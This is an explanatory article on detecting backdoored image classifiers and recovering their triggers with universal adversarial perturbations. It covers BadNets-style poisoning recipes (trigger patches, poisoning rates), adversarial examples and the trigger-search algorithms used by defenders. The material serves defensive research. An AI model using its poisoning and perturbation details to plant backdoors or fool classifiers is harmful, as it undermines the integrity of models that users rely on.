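# Universal adversarial perturbations for detecting backdoored models and recovering their triggers

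## Backdoors, triggers and universal perturbations

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a behaviour that someone hides in a trained machine-learning model and that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. A typical example is an image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly but assigns any photograph bearing the trigger to a class the attacker chose in advance, the target class. A universal adversarial perturbation (or universal perturbation) is a single pattern of pixel changes that alters a model's output when added to most images. Universal perturbations exist even in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) used them to look for backdoors, after observing that a backdoored model can be misled with a smaller perturbation than a clean model can.

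### Classifiers and their decision boundaries

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel for colour images), and returns one score per class. The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and the classifier returns ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. In a neural network, the last step converts raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, so an image with a probability of 0.80 for "7" and 0.15 for "1" gets the label 7.

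During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible on a large set of example images. The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set of images not used in training.

An image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its pixel values. As Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, assigning each image to its highest-scoring class divides the whole space into non-overlapping regions, one per class. Two neighbouring regions meet at a decision boundary, where their classes tie for the highest score. Changing an image's pixels moves its point, and the predicted class changes when the point crosses a boundary. Detection by universal perturbation relies on how far points must move to enter a given class's region.

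### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first backdoor attack of this kind. It considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a large network, and so pays someone else to train it or downloads a trained model. The user fixes the network's architecture, so a malicious trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, and the same weights must recognise both digits and triggers. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training data, that is, by adding altered examples to it.

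Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels as triggers on MNIST digits, and a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on traffic signs. The white square that later work associates with BadNets comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the attack to test a detector. In that version, the attacker picks a target class, say the digit 4, stamps a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images, and changes their labels to 4. These images make up between 10% and 20% of the training data. The attacker then trains the network in the usual way. The stamped images show all sorts of digits, and the square is the one feature that predicts their common label, so the network learns to associate the square with 4. In two of their own MNIST networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared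 to respond only to the trigger.

Wang and colleagues backdoored four classifiers, using the square as the trigger, and trained a version of each without the backdoor for comparison. The attack success rate is how often the model assigns an image containing the trigger to the target class.

| Task | Classes | Size of square (pixels) | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored model | Accuracy on clean images, clean twin |
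|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 4 × 4 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 4 × 4 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 5 × 5 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 × 24 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

A user who checks only accuracy will accept all four, because the validation set contains no images with the trigger and so never activates the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images does fall slightly, by 0.34 percentage points for MNIST and 2.62 for PubFig, but the user has no clean version of the same network to compare against. Gu and colleagues trained ninety MNIST networks with the single-pixel trigger, one for every pair of a source class (the digit that the trigger makes the network misclassify) and a target class. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean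 network's, and in some cases 0.05 points lower. On images with the trigger, the networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

The attack also depends on the trigger being absent from ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues verified that the bottom right corner of an MNIST image is always dark, so no normal digit could set off the backdoor by accident. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a page from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, gives a more realistic example. In it, a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Gu and colleagues tested a physical trigger by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. Their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

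*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from attacks that edit the weights directly and from attacks that build the malicious logic into the network's structure, where it can survive complete retraining on clean data. Data poisoning remains the most common method in the research literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year IARPA programme on finding backdoors. Xu and colleagues planted working backdoors by poisoning 1% of the training images, far less than in the white-square experiments.

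### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An attacker can make a classifier fail without interfering with its training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person. Attackers usually make an adversarial example by searching for a slight change that moves a single image across a decision boundary. This per-image perturbation generally has no effect on other images. Wang and colleagues say this distinguishes it from a trigger, which works on arbitrary images but requires someone to have altered the model first.

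"Slight" needs a definition, and three are in common use. Write the perturbation as a list *v* of changes, one for each pixel value:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |v₁| + |v₂| + …
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(v₁² + v₂² + …)
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |vᵢ|

In a four-pixel image, the pattern (3, 0, −4, 0) brightens one pixel by 3 and darkens another by 4. Its L1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7, its L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and its L-infinity norm is 4. The pattern (2, 2, 2, 2) brightens every pixel by 2, and its corresponding norms are 8, 4 and 2. The second pattern is therefore larger than the first by L1 but smaller by L2 and L-infinity.

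The same reversal happens in a full-size MNIST image, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A white square on a black corner changes sixteen values by 255 each, while a faint haze might change all 784 values by 10.

| Change to an MNIST image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 4 × 4 pixels | 4,080 | 1,020 | 255 |
| Haze of 10 on every pixel | 7,840 | 280 | 10 |

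A detector that searches for small perturbations will therefore tend to find either compact patches or faint changes spread across the image, depending on the norm its designer chose. Wang and colleagues wanted to find patches and used the L1 norm, though they applied it to a mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 that records how far the trigger overwrites each pixel. Measured this way, the white square has size 16.

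### Universal perturbations in clean models

Adversarial examples were already familiar when Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed change could do the same to nearly all images. In their notation *k̂(x)* is the label the classifier gives to image *x*, and they look for a perturbation *v* that meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
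2. P( k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition caps the size of *v*, measured in the chosen norm *p*, at ξ. The second requires that adding *v* to an image drawn at random from natural images changes its label with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, for instance, the same *v* must change the label of at least four images in five. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes.

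They computed such perturbations from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then tried them on 50,000 validation images that had played no part in the computation. The limits were 2,000 under the L2 norm and 10 under L-infinity. An average image in the set has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so in both cases the perturbation was at most about 4% of the size of the image, close to invisible. These were the fooling rates on the validation images for six networks then in use:

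| Network | L2 norm at most 2,000 | L-infinity norm at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Nobody had planted a backdoor in any of these networks, so finding a universal perturbation for a model does not by itself show that someone tampered with it.

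Such perturbations are also common and robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained a different perturbation for the same network each time they shuffled the 10,000 images, with little overlap between any two. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from just 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the label of more than 30% of validation images. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 had a fooling rate above 53% on each of the other five networks. Training VGG-F further on perturbed images only reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%.

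Those results date from 2016, but newer models still have this weakness. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes later work that found universal perturbations for object detection and for segmentation (labelling an image pixel by pixel). *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a single fixed pattern, computed on one large model for microscope images of tissue, also degraded six other models whose weights the attack never used.

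The universal perturbations in the 2016 work were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as success. A backdoor leads to one particular class, so a defender needs a targeted universal perturbation, which sends most images to a chosen class, and has to compute one for every class. Even the untargeted perturbations did not spread images evenly across labels. On GoogLeNet, most images ended up under a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected of occupying large regions of the image space. Some classes of a clean model may therefore be easier to reach than others, and a detector has to distinguish this natural unevenness from the shortcut to the target class that backdoor training creates.

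### What the defender has, and wants to know

Most of the methods that follow assume a defender who receives a finished model. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) assume that someone else has trained the classifier, the original training set is unavailable, and the defender can collect a small set of clean images with samples from every class. The defender does not know the trigger, or whether there is one. Wang and colleagues also assume that the defender has the computing power to run and probe the network. The size of the clean set varies. Xu and colleagues used 300 images for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 500 for a ten-class portion of ImageNet. Collecting samples from every class is easy for traffic signs but harder for a face recogniser trained to identify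 2,622 people.

This situation is common in practice. Yang and colleagues mention a government agency that buys a model with no right to see its training data, and a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's large model for its own customers. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or open repositories. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, the network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on those with the trigger.

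A search for universal perturbations needs some images to perturb, but not the model's training images. Some defenses assume more access than this, and others less. In *SCR* (2026), the defender has the whole suspect training set, controls the training, and tries to identify the poisoned images. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no images and can only feed inputs to the last part of the network and read the scores.

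A defender wants to know whether a model contains a backdoor, which class the backdoor targets, and what trigger activates it. A method can detect the backdoor but misidentify the target class. In one of Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, an existing method, TABOR, flagged all fifteen backdoored models, but it named the wrong class for one of them and, for two more, named the true class along with others that were not targets. Finding the trigger is the hardest task, because the defender must produce an actual pattern, called a recovered trigger, from a model that nobody has seen misbehave. It is also the easiest answer to check, by stamping the pattern on clean images and counting how many the model reclassifies as the suspected class.

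## Why a backdoor makes a small universal perturbation possible

Wang and colleagues introduced the idea of finding backdoors by perturbation size. They described a backdoor as a shortcut between regions of the input space. In a clean model, an image of class B has to change considerably to enter the region of class A. If an attacker has made A the target class, adding the trigger to any image is enough. Wang and colleagues pictured the trigger as an extra dimension. Ordinary images all have a low value along it, and any image that moves a short way up enters A, whatever its other features.

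### The shortcut inequality

Let T be the trigger, |T| its size and t the target class. For any class k, let c(k) be the cost of reaching it: the size of the smallest single perturbation that moves the images of all other classes into k. The argument then fits on one line:

c(t) ≤ |T| ≪ c(k), for every class k other than t

The left half follows almost by definition. The trigger moves all images into t, so the smallest perturbation that does so cannot be larger than the trigger.

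The "almost" is there for two reasons. First, a trigger that works on 97% of images only limits how large a perturbation is needed to move 97% of them to the target class. Second, the perturbations considered must include the kind of change the trigger makes. Universal perturbations are added to an image, whereas a stamped patch overwrites pixels. Adding 255 to a pixel and clipping at the maximum always gives white, so addition can reproduce a white square, but not a grey one, because the amount to add differs from image to image. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using masks, which allow pixels to be overwritten.

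The right half is an empirical claim, because the attacker did nothing to the other classes and the definition of a backdoor doesn't set a minimum for how hard they are to reach. Wang and colleagues supported the claim with six backdoored models. Four were the models with white-square triggers, and two were face recognisers that other researchers had backdoored by a different method. In all six, the target class needed the smallest mask of any class, far below the median size.

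### A worked example

Suppose a classifier computes two numbers from each image. The number *a* sums up everything that legitimately separates class A from class B, and runs from 2 to 6 for A images and from −6 to −2 for B images. The number *τ* is the brightness of one corner pixel, between 0 and 1, and is 0 in every ordinary image. A clean classifier predicts A when *a* > 0. The backdoored one predicts A when

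*a* + 20*τ* > 0

On ordinary images *τ* is 0, so the two classifiers always agree, and no accuracy test can tell them apart.

A universal perturbation from B to A has to work on the hardest image, at *a* = −6, so in the clean classifier it must raise *a* by more than 6. In the backdoored classifier, raising *τ* by 0.3 adds 20 × 0.3 = 6, so an increase just above 0.3 is enough. Moving A images into B takes as large a perturbation as before, because *τ* is already 0 and cannot go lower.

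| Universal perturbation | L1 size, clean classifier | L1 size, backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| From B into A | just over 6 | just over 0.3 |
| From A into B | just over 6 | just over 6 |

The attacker's trigger, *τ* = 1, adds 20 to the score when 6 would be enough, so the smallest perturbation that works is less than a third of the trigger's size. The difference in size depends on how steeply the score rises with the trigger. If the weight were 7 instead of 20, the trigger would still work on every B image, but the smallest perturbation would be about 0.86, close to the trigger's size.

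Triggers in real networks are also larger than they need to be. For the MNIST model, whose trigger mask had size 16, Wang and colleagues found a working mask of size 12. For PubFig, they found a mask of size 171, compared with 576 for the original. For one of the two borrowed face recognisers, they found a mask of size 311, compared with 3,481.

A surplus this large can make detection possible even when the trigger is not small. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a faint chessboard pattern as the trigger. The pattern had an L2 norm of 1.2, though 0.2 was enough for a working attack. They then searched for the smallest perturbation between each pair of classes. Pairs without a backdoor needed a norm of 1.243 on average, about the size of the trigger, so the claim |T| ≪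 c(k) was false for these models. But the backdoored pair needed only about 0.101, and the method detected all 25 backdoors. Detection requires c(t) to be far below c(k), and the trigger's size matters only as an upper bound on c(t).

### Why clean classes cost more to reach

A tiny change is enough to move most single images across a decision boundary. Xiang and colleagues started from the observation that moving a whole class with one perturbation takes a much larger change. They cited the original work on universal perturbations for this.

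On ImageNet, the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had an L2 norm of 2,000. They estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image. This estimate multiplies the norm of the per-image perturbation by the square root of the number of pixel values, which implies a per-image norm of roughly 50 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A perturbation that worked on most images was therefore about forty times as large as one made for a single image, and a tenth as large as the random noise needed.

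Geometry explains both ratios. The shortest path from an image to a flat boundary is perpendicular to that boundary. Suppose 100 images each lie at distance 1 from their nearest boundary, and their shortest paths point in 100 mutually perpendicular directions. A single perturbation that moves every image to its boundary must go 1 unit in each direction, so its length is √100 = 10. If all the paths pointed in the same direction, a perturbation of length 1 would be enough.

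Real networks fall between these extremes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest routes for many validation images and found that most of these routes lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. A random vector of norm 2,000 drawn from 100 of those dimensions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

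*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a theorem. If the boundary is flat near each image, every shortest route has length 1, and all the routes lie in a subspace of *m* dimensions, then there is a vector of L2 norm at most √(e·*m*)/δ, where e is about 2.718, such that for all but a fraction δ of images, either adding or subtracting it changes the label. For a linear classifier with ten classes, *m* is 9, and with δ = 0.2 the limit is about 25 times the per-image distance. For deep networks, *m* is usually larger than the number of classes, so the limit is too loose to explain how small their universal perturbations are. A second theorem in the paper uses curvature. Where the boundary bends towards an image, a sideways move reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat one. If this happens in the same directions for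 many images, a small universal perturbation exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such shared directions in deep networks.

These directions belong to particular classes. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, computed them class by class for several clean networks. Adding a mild pattern of diamond stripes made a CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. They also found that each class score was approximately the sum of two parts, one that depended only on the image's position along such a direction and one that depended on the rest of the image. The formula in the worked example, *a* + 20*τ*, has the same form, so the example resembles real networks in this respect.

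Jetley and colleagues concluded that networks use these same directions to classify ordinary images. A clean model therefore also has perturbations that move almost any image into one of its classes, and the backdoor's perturbation differs from them in size. So no definition can guarantee the right half of the inequality.

The backdoor also lets every image reach the target class along the trigger's direction, as if *m* were 1, so moving all images takes a perturbation only slightly larger than moving the most distant one. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bases a different test on this, checking whether per-image and universal perturbations have similar effects inside the network.

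### How poisoning moves the boundary

The worked example assumed a weight of 20 on the trigger. Two theoretical papers from 2026 derive such a weight from training on poisoned data.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers and two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker takes a fraction of one class, shifts each example by a distance α in a fixed direction, and flips its label. The quantity of interest is how much the trained classifier's score rises per unit of movement in that direction, which is the role of the 20. For squared-error training and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, they obtained, to a close approximation,

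weight on the trigger = Pα / (Q + Rα²)

where P, Q and R are positive and do not depend on α. The weight is positive for every α above zero, so poisoning always tilts the boundary towards the trigger. It peaks at α = √(Q/R) and then declines, because a smaller weight is enough to label strongly marked examples. For triggers well past the peak the weight falls roughly as 1/α, so the smallest perturbation along the trigger's direction grows in proportion to the trigger.

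Flynn and colleagues also found that the boundary shifts most easily in directions where clean data vary little, because the clean examples then constrain the classifier only weakly. The corner of an MNIST image is an extreme case because it is always dark. They also observed both effects in a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned.

Deep networks develop new features, which a linear classifier cannot do. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) added one feature to the linear model, a neuron that responds to the square of the input's position along its own direction. Their formulas for accuracy and attack success hold for any such direction, but their estimate of how much poisoning and trigger strength the attack needs assumes a direction that has fully adapted to the trigger. When they trained the direction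 by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. The neuron then detects the trigger, which makes the attack easier. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, keeping the same success rate requires a trigger ten times as strong in a model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong in a model that learns features.

Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. Seddik and Seddik showed that the effects proportional to the poisoned fraction π cancel between the two clean classes, leaving a change of order π².

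A squared response also changes the size of the shortcut. With 20*τ*² in the worked example, the smallest perturbation becomes √0.3, or about 0.55, which is larger than 0.3 but still far below 6. Both theories cover only two classes, so they explain how a shortcut forms but not how it compares with the routes into a model's many other classes.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, made that comparison in trained networks. They worked in the latent representation, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. For each class they looked for the shortest vector that, added to the representation of every clean image, gives that class the highest score. The final layer is linear, so this is a convex problem, and a standard solver finds the true minimum. They then expressed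 each class's length as a number of standard deviations from the average over classes, for a clean model and for models under six different attacks:

| Data | Classes | Clean model: lowest class | Attacked models: poisoned class | Attacked models: next-lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 |
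| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 |

The poisoned class was the easiest to reach in all eighteen attacked models. The rows are not comparable, because the number of classes limits how extreme a value can be. With ten classes, no value can lie more than three standard deviations from the average. The CIFAR-10 figure of −2.92 is close to that limit, so the other nine classes were almost equally hard to reach.

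Iwahana and colleagues attribute the result to training, which pulls the boundary of the poisoned class towards the clean images. The vector they computed for that class closely resembled the real trigger's effect on the representation. These findings are the most direct evidence of the shortcut, but they concern distances near the end of the network. A defender who works with pixels still has to find a small change to the image that produces the short move in the representation.

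### What the argument assumes

The step from "this model has a backdoor" to "one class has an unusually small universal perturbation" depends on four conditions.

1. The trigger is small, or at least some small perturbation has the same effect. Attackers have a reason to keep triggers inconspicuous, but inconspicuous is not the same as small. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a tennis ball in a photograph of a dog, which nobody would find suspicious although it changes a great many pixels.

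2. The trigger works on nearly all inputs. An attacker can restrict it to images of one source class, and then |T| no longer limits the cost of moving every other class. In practice the restriction is often leaky. When Xiang and colleagues poisoned only images of cars, the trigger also sent many images of other classes to the target in many of the resulting classifiers.

3. The attacker chose few target classes. A cost is unusually low only by comparison with the rest, so a model with backdoors into most of its classes would have no outlier on the low side. Wang and colleagues assume that the majority of classes are untouched, and Xiang and colleagues that there is at most one target.

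4. The search comes close to the true minimum. In the inequality, c(t) is the smallest perturbation that exists, but a search through pixel space returns only the smallest it has found. If it stops early on the target class, the class looks as expensive as the others. Xiang and colleagues did not even minimise size directly. They started from a perturbation of zero, let it grow until 80% of a class had moved, and relied on the gap between backdoored and clean pairs being wide enough to survive the imprecision.

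## How the smallest perturbation for each class is searched for

A defender has to search for the smallest perturbation step by step, because it cannot be read directly from the network's weights. The usual search adds a pattern to some clean images and measures the network's score for the class under test. It then computes the gradient, a list of how much that score would change per unit of change in each pixel of the pattern. With access to the weights, the whole gradient can be computed in one backward pass through the network, called back-propagation. The search changes the pattern slightly in the direction that raises the score, then repeats. Methods differ in how the pattern alters an image, which images' classifications it has to change, and how it is kept small.

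### The original loop for universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations out of per-image ones. They computed each of these with an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had introduced earlier. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts A when f(x) = w·x + b is positive. The shortest step from x to the boundary is then

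r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and a two-pixel image x = (3, 4), f(x) is 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the perturbation is r = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. At the new point (0.6, 0.8), f is 0, so the point is exactly on the boundary. A real network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each class's boundary and moves toward the nearest one. It then lengthens the total step by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

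The universal loop takes a set of images, a norm, a size limit ξ and a required fooling rate, and then works as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v already has a different label from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v and add the resulting step to v.
4. If v now exceeds ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
5. After a pass through all the images, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it is high enough, or else make another pass.

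The replacement in step 4, called projection, depends on the norm. The pattern (3, 0, −4, 0) has an L2 norm of 5, so with an L2 limit of 4, projection scales the whole pattern down to (2.4, 0, −3.2, 0). With an L-infinity limit of 3, it changes only the −4, giving (3, 0, −3, 0).

A backdoor detector needs the smallest perturbation for each class, which this loop doesn't find. The user sets the size limit in advance, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say they were looking for a sufficiently small perturbation, not the smallest. The loop is also untargeted. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, DeepFool cannot be aimed at a chosen class. This is because it moves toward the nearest boundary, but a defender could change it to always move toward the class under test.

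Even for a single image, the measured size of the smallest perturbation depends heavily on the algorithm. On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for a method that takes one gradient step. DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

### The additive search for each pair of classes

Xiang and colleagues fixed the success rate and let the size vary. For a source class s and a target class t, they wanted the v that solves

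minimise d(v), subject to f([x + v]) = t for at least a fraction π of the images x in class s

Here d is the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm, f(x) is the predicted label, and the square brackets mean clipping pixel values to the permitted range.

A gradient search cannot use this condition directly. A tiny change to v usually changes no labels at all, so the fraction of moved images has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Xiang and colleagues instead raised the average probability that the network assigns to t. If an image's probability for t goes from 0.10 to 0.15, its label stays the same, but the search registers progress. The procedure takes the classifier, the clean images of class s, the class t, the fraction π and a step size:

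1. Start with v = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the average probability of t over the images of class s, and move v one step along it.
3. Count the images that the classifier now labels t. Stop if the share has reached π, or if v has hit an upper limit on its size.

The search returns the perturbation v and its norm. The defender repeats the search for every ordered pair of classes, so ten classes require 90 searches.

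These steps do not penalise the size of the perturbation. Xiang and colleagues considered a penalty but left it out because choosing its weight would probably need a separate search. Without a penalty, the step size matters. If it is too large, the search may end after a few steps with a perturbation much bigger than necessary, and if it is too small, the search takes very long.

Other settings matter less. On 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a four-pixel trigger, Xiang and colleagues varied π between 0.4 and 0.9, and the detection rate never fell below 80%. Ten clean images per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the backdoors, and the rate levelled off above 25 images per class. Ignoring images that had already moved to t, which otherwise keep influencing the gradient, barely changed detection.

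### The mask-and-pattern search

Wang and colleagues searched for two things at once: the mask m, with its values from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel. Each pixel of the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

With a mask value of m = 0.25, an original value of 200 and a pattern value of 0, the result is 150. Each pixel in a colour image has three colour values but only one mask value, so the mask gives the trigger's location and the pattern gives its appearance.

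For each class t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. In this formula f gives the network's probabilities, and the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of t. It is about 4.6 when the network gives t a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask multiplied by a weight λ. The pattern carries no penalty of its own, because its colours have no effect where the mask is zero.

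If λ is too large, the mask is small but moves too few images into class t, and if λ is too small, the mask works but is larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in class t. They found that detection was not sensitive to this threshold, nor to whether the images came from the training set or the test set. The value of λ can matter when it is fixed. In a fixed-λ version of the method that Xiang and colleagues ran for comparison, lowering λ from 1.5 to 1.0 reduced the share of clean classifiers that passed the test from 84% to 76%.

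Each search produces one mask and one pattern for a single class, so ten classes need ten searches. The defender then compares the mask sizes and looks for an outlier.

### What the two forms can represent

An additive perturbation can represent a faint pattern exactly but not, for example, a grey square. The mask form can represent patches of any colour. It can also represent blending, where the attacker mixes a second picture into the image. For a blend at 20% strength, m is 0.2 everywhere.

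The mask form represents faint patterns poorly. Rearranging the formula gives x′ = x + m·(Δ − x), so a pixel changes less the closer it already is to the pattern's colour. With a white pattern, a mask value of about 0.04 brightens a black pixel by 10 but leaves a white pixel unchanged. Across all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this mask has an L1 norm of about 31, nearly twice the 16 of a solid 4 by 4 square, although a person would hardly notice the change.

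In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) defended the focus on small patches by arguing that if a mask with low values everywhere changes the label, every clean image must lie near the boundary and the network's output must change steeply. They concluded that such a network would be too sensitive to small random changes to be of practical use. This does not follow, because the steepness may be confined to one direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random vector in that space typically has less than 2% of its length along any given direction, so noise would rarely set off a faint chessboard trigger. Xiang and colleagues' classifiers with such a trigger correctly labelled 91.2% of clean test images, compared with 91.5% for classifiers without a backdoor.

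A defender who does not know how the attacker inserted the trigger can search for a change to the network's internal values instead of its input pixels. Xiang and colleagues did this by adding v to the output of the first convolutional layer. They tested it on a trigger that multiplied selected pixels by 1.02 and on one that overwrote a patch. The internal search detected both triggers, while the pixel search detected only the multiplying one. Because the internal search doesn't produce a pattern of pixels, its result doesn't directly show what the trigger looks like.

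The two methods also differ in which images they try to move. Wang and colleagues required one mask to work on images from all other classes, which suits a trigger that works on images from any class. The pairwise search of Xiang and colleagues needs to move images from only one class, so it can also find a trigger that the attacker restricted to that class.

### Why a search can stop at a poor solution

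Gradient steps are guaranteed to approach the smallest perturbation only if the problem is convex, which roughly means that the quantity being minimised is shaped like a single bowl. For a deep network, this quantity has many dips and flat stretches, so the result depends on where the search starts.

A variant of the earlier two-class example shows how this can hide a backdoor. Suppose that the trigger consists of two corner pixels, with brightnesses τ₁ and τ₂, and that the network responds only if both are bright. It predicts A when

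*a* + 20τ₁τ₂ > 0

The B image that is hardest to move has *a* = −6 and both pixels dark. Setting both pixels to about 0.55 moves it, because 20 × 0.55 × 0.55 is just over 6. This perturbation has an L1 size of about 1.1, whereas raising *a* instead would require an L1 size of just over 6.

Suppose a search raises the score minus 0.5 times the L1 size of the perturbation. If both pixels start at 0.1, brightening either one raises the score by 20 × 0.1 = 2 per unit, which exceeds the penalty of 0.5. The gain per unit grows as the pixels brighten, and the search finds the shortcut. If both pixels start at 0.01, the gain is only 0.2 per unit, less than the penalty, so the search returns them to zero. It keeps raising *a*, which gains 1 per unit, until *a* passes 6. The resulting perturbation is more than five times as large as necessary, and class A looks as hard to reach as it would in a clean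 model.

Such failures also occur in real networks. Xiang and colleagues found that, for some classes of some classifiers, the mask search never reached the required success rate, even with a target of 80% or 50%. They stopped those searches at an upper size limit and excluded the results, which would have distorted the comparison between classes. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) measured how the starting point affects untargeted universal perturbations. On three deep networks, starting from a perturbation computed for a smaller network, rather than from random noise, raised the fooling rate by 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points. A defender can likewise start the trigger search from a universal perturbation computed for the suspect model.

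### Searching without images

All the searches so far need clean images. Mopuri and Garg found a way to compute an untargeted universal perturbation without them. They fed the perturbation into the network on its own, with no image underneath, and adjusted it to produce the strongest possible response in every convolutional layer. The loss is

−log(ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓ_K)

where ℓᵢ is the average activation in layer i. Because the loss uses the product, a single strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. After each step they clipped the perturbation to at most 10 per pixel value, and every 300 steps they scaled it down to half that range, since values stuck at the limit stop responding to updates. The idea is that a pattern which floods the early layers with meaningless activity drowns out the image's own features.

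The comparison below is with the original loop at the same limit of 10.

| Network | Fooling rate, no images | Fooling rate, 10,000 images | Time, no images | Time, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 93.7% | 69 s | 3,507 s |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 93.3% | 54 s | 3,947 s |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 78.9% | 128 s | 13,781 s |

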